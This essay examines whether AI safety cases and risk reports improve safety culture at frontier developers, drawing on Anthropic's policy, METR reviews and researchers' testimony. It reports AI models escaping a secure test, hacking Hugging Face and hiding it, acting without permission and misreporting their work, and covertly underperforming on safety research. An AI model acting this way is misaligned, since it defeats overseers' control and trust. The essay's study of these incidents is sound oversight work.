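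California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a model report, which covers a model's risks and safeguards. A separate measure in the code asks them to promote a healthy risk culture.

| Document | Who examines it | Who decides on release |
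|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case | A corporate governance body | The company |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Internal experts, and outside reviewers in some circumstances | The company |
| OpenAI's capability and safeguards reports | An internal safety group | The company |
| Model report under the EU code | The AI Office | The company |
| Published documents under California's law | Officials and the public | The company |

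None of these arrangements makes a developer wait for an outsider to accept the document, although governments may have other ways to stop a release. Wilkinson and others thought this outside acceptance mattered most in older industries. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's current framework, calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

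Anthropic's policy describes something closer to a safety case regime, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard unilaterally. But it promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it is building, it will require a strong safety argument of itself and delay development if necessary.

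### What Buhl and colleagues expected

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected an explicit safety argument to expose gaps in developers' risk assessments, which are likely to contain errors because the field is new. They thought it would also show what follows when the evidence changes, for example when a safeguard stops working. People who disagreed could identify the claim in dispute, and senior managers who did not know a system well could see why a test result mattered.

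They proposed that one team write the safety case, a second team review it and the company's leaders then decide. They argued that the added work would be mainly record-keeping, because a developer that already managed its risks well would have done most of the rest.

These expectations are reasonable but add little evidence. For most of the benefits, Buhl and colleagues cite the Health Foundation's review, the related paper by Sujan and colleagues, and the interviews by Rinehart and colleagues. An AI company that adopts safety cases because of these claims relies on the opinions of practitioners in older industries.

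### Anthropic's Safeguards Report

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people produce chemical or biological weapons. It introduced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, and wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed these safeguards met its own standard. The report served a similar purpose to a safety case, though it was not called one, because Anthropic had to argue from evidence that it had met a stated objective.

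Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the report and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he found the work helpful because "just the act of writing everything up" meant gathering information from many sources. He felt that it left the company much better able to see its biggest weaknesses and the most important parts of its argument. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also calls the work "useful for our internal understanding".

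The document also seems to have influenced later decisions, unlike the offshore safety cases that reportedly went unused. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block dangerous requests but exempts some trusted customers. Karnofsky says that when staff discussed granting an exemption or changing the filters, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the report. He thinks this generally discouraged changes that would increase risk.

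This is some of the most direct testimony from inside an AI company, but it is one person's impression of work he helped do. An example of a weakness that the writing exposed, or of a risky change that somebody abandoned, would make it stronger.

Karnofsky also gives much of the credit for better safeguards to the policy behind the report. Making models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into giving dangerous help, needed cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The policy made resistance to jailbreaks a declared company goal, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. A company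 could do all of this without writing a safety argument.

The policy was less successful at giving staff a common understanding of security. Some believed the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought its aim was more modest. Karnofsky also worries that concentrating on a few measures led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements, which critics of safety cases expect to happen with safety cases too.

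### Pressure to reach the convenient answer

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet much stricter standards once its models crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky thought it could not meet them in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

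One of these thresholds concerned models that could automate AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

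The company deserves credit for reporting voluntarily. But the old rule was flawed because it required a developer to write a safety argument only after reaching an unwelcome conclusion about its own model. Some American chemical firms responded to a similar threshold by moving chemicals off-site. An AI developer cannot move a capability elsewhere, but it can avoid the requirement by judging unclear evidence in its own favor.

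Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that introduced Risk Reports and no longer implied that the company would pause on its own whenever it could not keep risks low. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in a document that only has to describe the risk, "whatever it is", than in a safety case, which is meant to show that the company has met a standard.

Karnofsky had pushed for these changes for about a year, so he has an interest in their success. The company also changed two things at once. If its reports are now more candid, the reason could be that writers no longer have to argue for safety, or that an honest answer no longer risks stopping the company's work. The second change also gives managers less reason to fix the problems a report reveals, because the report has fewer consequences. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance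 reviews will still be a strong incentive.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and send it, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the report's argument relies heavily on the claim that competitors would create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

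At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full text of the company's *Risk Report* (2026), and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. The Nimrod safety case, by contrast, was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. But people can ignore a document that is easy to obtain, and the report's part on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, is more than 65 pages long.

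That part also looks a lot like a safety case. It sets out a "core argument" in eight numbered claims, including several that a particular risk is low or unlikely and one that the company has considered the right threats. It also has a section on limitations and a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, evaluates the assessment. The writers call the document a risk report, but they still argue for a reassuring conclusion. This is not necessarily a fault, because they may have good reasons to think the risk is low. But if arguing for safety distorts people's judgement, changing the document's name offers limited protection.

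METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the public version of Anthropic's report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions also limited what METR could publish about its estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redactions were needed to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing others how to speed up AI development.

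METR's finding means that outsiders cannot judge from the public version how much Anthropic knows. It does not show that the writers deceived themselves, since they may have fully understood the acceleration and left it out for the reasons McCandlish gave. Anthropic's policy relies partly on employees who have the full text to object if the published version omits too much. Knowing whether any of them objected in August, and what happened next, would help in judging the company's safety culture.

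Anthropic must get an outside review only when its public report has significant redactions and it concludes that a model has crossed its current threshold for automated AI research, although the trust can also ask for one. The company's own judgement therefore still determines when it must get a full outside review, much as it once determined when the company had to write an affirmative case. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

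Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions, but METR still cannot block a release. If people are more careful when they expect a well-informed reader, Anthropic's next Risk Report should be more careful. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that OpenAI also plans to let third parties evaluate its models.

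### Clymer's testimony

Joshua Clymer, a co-author of an early paper on safety cases for AI, expects most of their value to come from "improving the clarity of researchers' thinking". He says that thinking about how to write a safety case has helped him better understand how to reduce the risks of AI.

Clymer gives the example of a model that turns hostile in one conversation out of ten million. A test of one million conversations would probably miss this, but a service that handled a hundred million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. He imagines that one of these hostile copies then persuades other copies with the same argument that turned it hostile. Trying to rule this out led him to think that developers may need to use models with different weaknesses, so that one bad argument does not affect them all. He says that few people are thinking about this and that he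 would not be either if he had not considered how to make a comprehensive safety case.

This is more informative than a general statement that safety cases clarify thinking, because it identifies the claim that caused trouble (that tests would reveal any serious fault) and the idea that resulted. Engineers in older industries describe the same process. Clymer still thinks that publishing a safety case takes more work than it is worth, and that most people would do better to spend their time on ordinary safety research at an AI company.

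Clymer's example has limits, though. His safety case was hypothetical, so he had no release date to meet and no manager waiting for approval, and he could conclude that the problem was very hard without disappointing anyone. Someone listing ways AI could go wrong might also have had the same idea. Nobody has shown that a developer changed a system because of it.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers in practice", meaning that it would make them worse at finding the truth. They would be arguing that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is.

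He has two further reasons for preferring risk reports. He doubts that companies will be able to make strong safety cases for the most dangerous systems if AI advances quickly, so the effort would be unproductive. He also thinks it is more useful to collect evidence that people with different views can use, because experts disagree so much about the risks. He particularly worries about tests that researchers would cite if the results were reassuring but that nobody would act on if the results indicated danger.

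In his main objection, Greenblatt predicts an effect that he does not report having seen. The accountability experiments give his prediction some support, because people who had already taken a position spent their effort defending it. Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic also partly supports it. But the pressure he describes came from what would happen if the company found a dangerous capability, and a risk report with the same consequences would create much the same pressure. The document he found so helpful, moreover, argued that the company had met its standard.

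The worry about one-sided tests is easier to check. Before running a test, a developer could write down which result would delay a release. An outsider could later see how often such results occurred and whether the delays followed. This would work for either kind of document.

Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases would have only a small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones, and that companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily if they cannot make a strong one. Karnofsky similarly did not believe that any leading company would significantly slow development because of this kind of policy. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and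 security could catch up. The decision was costly, and no outside reviewer had ordered it. It does not refute either prediction, because pausing releases is not the same as pausing development, and the company may have acted for reasons other than its Risk Reports.

Clymer and Greenblatt partly agree. Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, because safety cases take more work and would restrict developers more, which makes a law requiring them harder to pass. They could both be right, since Clymer is describing what happened when he thought freely about a difficult problem, while Greenblatt is predicting what will happen to people whose employer wants to release a model.

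### Looking for doubts and testing understanding

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers have blind spots about their own systems. It proposes giving other people, inside and outside the company, the explicit job of finding flaws in the safety case. These would include outside "safety-case red-teamers", who attack the argument as security testers attack a network. Steve Barrett later led an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. The reviewers raised new concerns that affected how far the case applied and how useful it was for decisions. They already favoured outside review, but the result suggests that a capable developer can miss important problems in its own argument.

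The 2025 paper also shows how easily people can become too confident in an argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993^7 is roughly 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, the chance that all seven hold falls below 50%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support would justify more confidence. Even so, a manager who finds each of the seven claims convincing might not realise how doubtful the conclusion is.

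Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on such claims, but thought that trying could improve the safety case. They suggest having several AI models act as the experts who make estimates. This may make the estimates easier to reproduce, but people could benefit less from the exercise. An engineer who has to defend a figure of 90% may discover that she has no evidence for it, and she is less likely to discover this if a model supplies the figure.

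*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. A company can now use AI to generate a coherent safety case that nobody there understands, and the paper warns that pressure to release models quickly leaves less time to notice this.

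They therefore propose assessing understanding separately. The person who decides on a release would write a "personal understanding statement", claiming to understand the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting and the argument for safety. The statement would have to show that the person can explain and reason about each of these, predict the effects of changes, and challenge and revise the argument. The person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For example, an executive might be asked which claims would fail if a model could tell when it was being tested.

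This is the most direct proposal yet for measuring safety awareness in AI companies. It could also expose an executive who approves a document without reading it, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI system to write its code, and the analysis led them to change the system, the decision and the safety argument. They devised tests for the decision-maker but did not give them to anyone, so it is not yet known whether the tests can distinguish understanding from a rehearsed answer. Companies might also learn to coach their executives to pass them.

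### The missing surveys

No AI developer appears to have published surveys of its safety culture from before and after it began writing safety cases or risk reports, so outsiders have to rely mostly on impressions. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the industry closely, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. Even if correct, his view cannot show whether the company's documents changed that culture.

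Anthropic has some records that could help. Its policy requires a channel for staff to report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish, and quarterly updates to the board on those reports. In early 2026 it expanded the channel and also let employees make informal inquiries. The number of reports would be as hard to interpret as other counts of reported hazards, but the company could also record how often a report changed a decision.

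The EU code's measure on risk culture lists, among the signs of a healthy culture, anonymous surveys in which staff say that they are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the company's safety framework. Comfort and knowing how to raise concerns are self-reported, but a survey could test understanding of the framework with factual questions. A company about to write its first safety case could also use the survey to measure the case's effect, by giving it to the staff who will work on the case and to a similar group who will not, then repeating it after the release decision.

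## How far the evidence applies to AI developers

There are no before-and-after surveys from AI companies, so any prediction of how safety cases will affect their safety culture has to be based on evidence from older industries. People in those industries reported benefits under certain conditions, only some of which AI companies meet.

| Condition | Does it hold at AI companies? | Could anyone create it? |
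|---|---|---|
| A recent disaster | Partly: serious incidents, but nothing like Piper Alpha | Nobody should, though companies can study near misses |
| Known hazards | Only some | Partly, as companies share what they find |
| A stable system | No | Only by releasing models less often |
| A reviewer able to refuse | Only inside the company | Yes, by law or binding agreement |
| Wide participation in the writing | Doubtful: many can read the documents, but few write them | Yes, quite cheaply |
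| Time to act on the findings | Sometimes | Yes, at a commercial cost |

### A shock, unfamiliar hazards and the right people

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident began a broader shift in thinking at AI labs. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was one of two developments that had "added urgency" to the company's work on safeguards.

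The breach was much milder than the Piper Alpha fire, but if staff become more careful after writing a safety case, it too could be the reason, rather than the safety case. The date of the shift in attitudes is also uncertain. The commentator Andrew Curran thought attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to change in June, before the breach, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

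A series of harmless escapes could also have the opposite effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the "normalization of deviance" before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when NASA came to accept faults as normal because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes similar to OpenAI's in their internal tests.

Offshore companies already knew that leaking gas burns, and in their safety cases they had to work out where it might leak and who would be in the way. AI developers are still discovering what kinds of hazard they have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its pre-release tests had not covered, paused access and wrote new tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*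 (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a hazard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal in training. Some proposals for AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under such a rule, it is unclear whether the wrong goal counts as a hazard before the model could do that much harm, or who decides. Engineers who leave it out will learn nothing about it from writing the safety case.

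But there is also more to learn when hazards are unfamiliar. According to the McDermid Square, a diagram from British military guidance that Habli and colleagues describe, a safety case needs more argument, evidence and independence as the problem and solution become more novel. Frontier AI is novel in both respects.

Finding unfamiliar hazards takes several kinds of knowledge, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) lists five: the technology, the standards, how systems fail in practice, the setting, and judgement about risk. In Siddique's example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor problem in a supervised factory but critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not understand a warning signal. At an AI company, the people writing a safety case would ideally include those who choose the training data, run the model and deal with its users. Anthropic lets many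 employees read its risk reports, but reading is a poor substitute for taking part if people learn mainly by writing. Wider participation would be the easiest of the missing conditions to create, because it requires staff time but no new law or agreement with competitors.

### Three years against two months

Under the original British rules, offshore companies had to resubmit a safety case every three years, usually for the same installation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra (reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) in November. At one model every two months, a developer would release 18 models between two offshore submissions.

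Offshore companies had six months to submit their first safety cases, and the regulator had two more years to assess them. On that timetable, an AI developer would receive the regulator's assessment more than two years after replacing the model that the safety case covered.

A developer with a new model would naturally reuse the previous safety case and change only what is different, since many safeguards carry over from one model to the next. But the writers have to notice every difference that matters. Kroll and colleagues describe how this went wrong at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

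A company could instead write one long-lived safety case for its shared safeguards and a short one for whatever is new in each model. Engineers have developed "modular" safety cases for systems that change, though Habli and colleagues call the wider adoption of these cases an open question. One advantage of short cycles is that people who write several safety cases a year get more practice and soon find out whether their predictions were right.

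Companies can also make time to act. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety team found that the model sometimes continued without permission and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An internal review can lead a company to hold back a model, but the company remains free to decide differently next time. To veto a release, an outside reviewer would need legal or contractual power and enough specialists to answer within weeks.

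### Writing after the model is finished

Feakins and colleagues reviewed research on AI safety cases and found that most of it treats a safety case as an argument, written after development, that a finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but only as one step in a much longer argument. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

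For an AI model, those choices include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a more capable model whose reasoning people cannot easily read. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer has to show how it controlled each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. They also suggest that arguments about an organisation's culture matter more for more capable systems, because a careful organisation is more important when the model is more dangerous. They criticise an earlier paper for implying that such arguments matter only for less capable systems.

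Writing a safety case late should weaken any effect on awareness, because a discovery can no longer change much. Suppose the writers find that the training data included instructions for making a dangerous virus. Before training, the company could have removed them. Afterwards it has to add a filter, retrain the model at great expense or argue that the instructions do not matter. Arguing takes the least work, and the writers may already have a release date to meet. They are in much the same position as the people in Tetlock's experiment who learned too late that they would have to justify their verdict. The engineers who chose the data may also have moved on to the next model, so the people who could learn most may not take part.

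A safety case written only for release can also miss hazards inside the company. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A sound safety case for those products might therefore not have covered the agents that escaped from an internal test. Anthropic's staff also made heavy use of Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this in one of its regular risk reports, which do not depend on a release.

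Feakins and colleagues mostly reviewed published proposals, so they cannot show what companies do in private, and they did not measure awareness. Fast releases weaken their criticism a little, because a safety case that comes too late for one model may be early enough for the next, but only if the people training that model get the findings before they start.

### When an AI model drafts the safety case

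A safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges*. Writing a large safety case can take months, so companies that release a model every two months have a strong reason to automate the work. Researchers tried this as early as 2023, when they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 32 safety cases modelled on two existing ones (*GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*).

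Most research of this kind evaluates the quality of the document. Siddique cites a study in which 64% of a model's answers in a hazard analysis contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT listed. Today's models are much better, but better drafts could make the effect on awareness worse. Engineers still have to think about the system when they correct half of a draft, but they may only skim one that is nearly perfect.

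Siddique argues that a draft narrows what its reviewers think about, an effect he calls the "competence shadow". They start to see hazards in the draft's terms. They spend their time on the finite job of checking what it contains instead of looking for what it leaves out. If they think of a hazard that the draft lacks, they may doubt their own judgement. Once managers have seen a model produce a draft in minutes, they allow less time for the whole analysis.

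In Siddique's theory, these four effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone would find half of a system's hazards, and each effect leaves her with 80% of her ability. Together they leave her with 0.8^4, or about 41%, of her ability, so she finds about 20% of the hazards herself. If the AI model finds half of them, and its list overlaps with hers only by chance, the finished document covers about 60%. That is more than she would have found alone, but she has done much less of the thinking. If she and the model had worked separately at full ability and then combined their lists, they would have covered 75%.

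These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out what she learns by reading the model's list. Siddique's own figures are mostly estimates too, such as his suggestion that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. If this also happens with safety cases, interviews and surveys will become even less reliable, because the engineers who learned least may report that they learned a lot.

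Companies can automate the criticism of a safety case as well as the writing. Yu and colleagues had four models, all now old, review safety cases. The models found some real faults, but they also invented some and made comments too general to be useful. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes that software should grade objections written by a language model. In earlier work, two safety experts had judged such objections and agreed little about how good they were. A company that automated the drafting, the objections and the grading could end up with a thoroughly criticised safety case that no employee had thought hard about.

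Engineers who rely on a draft also have to trust the model that wrote it. But according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% on matching tasks presented as capabilities research, and open refusals explained little of the gap.

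AI could help engineers think more if they finished their own analysis first and then asked the model what they had missed. Siddique describes this arrangement, and in his theory it removes two of the four effects. *Trusting the Tool* similarly notes that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. A model could also raise objections that engineers had to answer without its help, much as the engineers at QNX had to argue against their own safety case. These approaches take longer than accepting a draft, and managers who brought in AI to save time may not allow them.

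### Awareness or authority

On 24 November 2026, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to report serious concern among employees at Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. Employees also feared that their leaders would put profit before safety.

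These people clearly know that their work may be dangerous, but they may not know the specific hazards of each model or the controls on them. People who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, the report suggests that many employees lack the authority to act.

Awareness may also differ by rank. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) reports that several sources thought some top executives were out of touch with the risks. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint. This belief is also convenient, because it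 excuses them from acting first. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in releases show that a company can hold back a model on its own, at least for a while.

A safety case could make a general fear harder to dismiss by making it specific. "This model frightens me" might become "we rely on a test that the model can recognise", which a manager would have to answer. But leaders can postpone dealing with specific hazards too, as some hospital boards did. In a worse example from Kroll and colleagues, the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped to cause the bank's collapse.

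Kroll and colleagues point out that letting people raise a concern does not prevent an accident. Prevention depends on whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat such a concern as decisive. An AI company could make that commitment by writing down which gaps in a safety case would stop a release and who could enforce the rule.

Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they also warn against treating culture as something a company can install. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and power relations, and it determines which actions people regard as legitimate. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but only if the airline has accepted that safety will sometimes cost it money. Appointing an official critic does not by itself create such a culture. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent is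 insincere or colleagues see it as a formality.

This is a good reason not to expect one document to transform a company, but managers may still be able to change a culture on purpose. In Zohar's experiment, weekly feedback to supervisors improved safety climate, and Kroll and colleagues accept that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety. Safety cases might work similarly if writing them got people into the habit of asking for evidence and managers visibly acted on the answers.

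### Studies that companies could run

AI companies release products often, so they have many chances each year to observe what happens when people write a safety case. Habli and colleagues warn that controlling a project too tightly can hide the circumstances that matter most, so a useful study would have to avoid disrupting ordinary work.

A company could test the effect of safety cases by introducing them to its teams at different times. Suppose 12 teams each look after a different product or safeguard. Each quarter, the company randomly picks three more teams to start writing safety cases, and every team takes a test on the hazards of its own system. If each group's scores rise soon after it starts, the writing is a likely cause, because an event like the Hugging Face breach would affect all the teams at once. The main weakness is that teams talk to one another, so those still waiting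 would pick up ideas from those already writing, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

The same study could test the effect of automating the first draft. Half of the teams would write their own, and the other half would edit one from an AI model. Everyone would then take the test without the document. With only six teams in each half, the company could easily miss a modest difference.

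Short surveys of safety climate every two months would show whether an improvement lasts and whether it followed the writing of the safety case or some outside event. The main weakness is that the workforce changes. If the most worried employees resign, the average score may rise even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers could follow the same people over time, but employees might then doubt that their answers were anonymous.

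Someone could test reviewers by planting flaws in a draft safety case, such as a test result from an older model, then removing any the reviewers missed before the company relies on the safety case. The main weakness of this test is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because they include only mistakes that someone has already thought of.

Comparing two independent reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. Greenwell and colleagues' two readers found 15 and 18 flaws in the European airspace safety case, with four in common. They found 29 different flaws between them, but if every flaw were equally easy to find, the total would be about 68 (15 × 18 / 4). The true total was probably lower, because one reader stopped marking a repeated error, which reduced the overlap.

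The cheapest study would be to record the decisions that a company changed as a result of writing its safety case. Each entry would describe a gap found during the writing, who found it, what the company had planned and what it did instead. The record should also include gaps that led to no change, since these would help to show whether staff lacked awareness or authority. The British offshore regulator did something similar when it analysed what its queries had led to.

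The main weakness is that people may credit the safety case with changes they would have made anyway, especially if their managers want to see results. The company could reduce this problem by writing down its plans before it starts work on the safety case. It could also ask outsiders, such as the METR staff who already have employee-level access at Anthropic, to keep the record.
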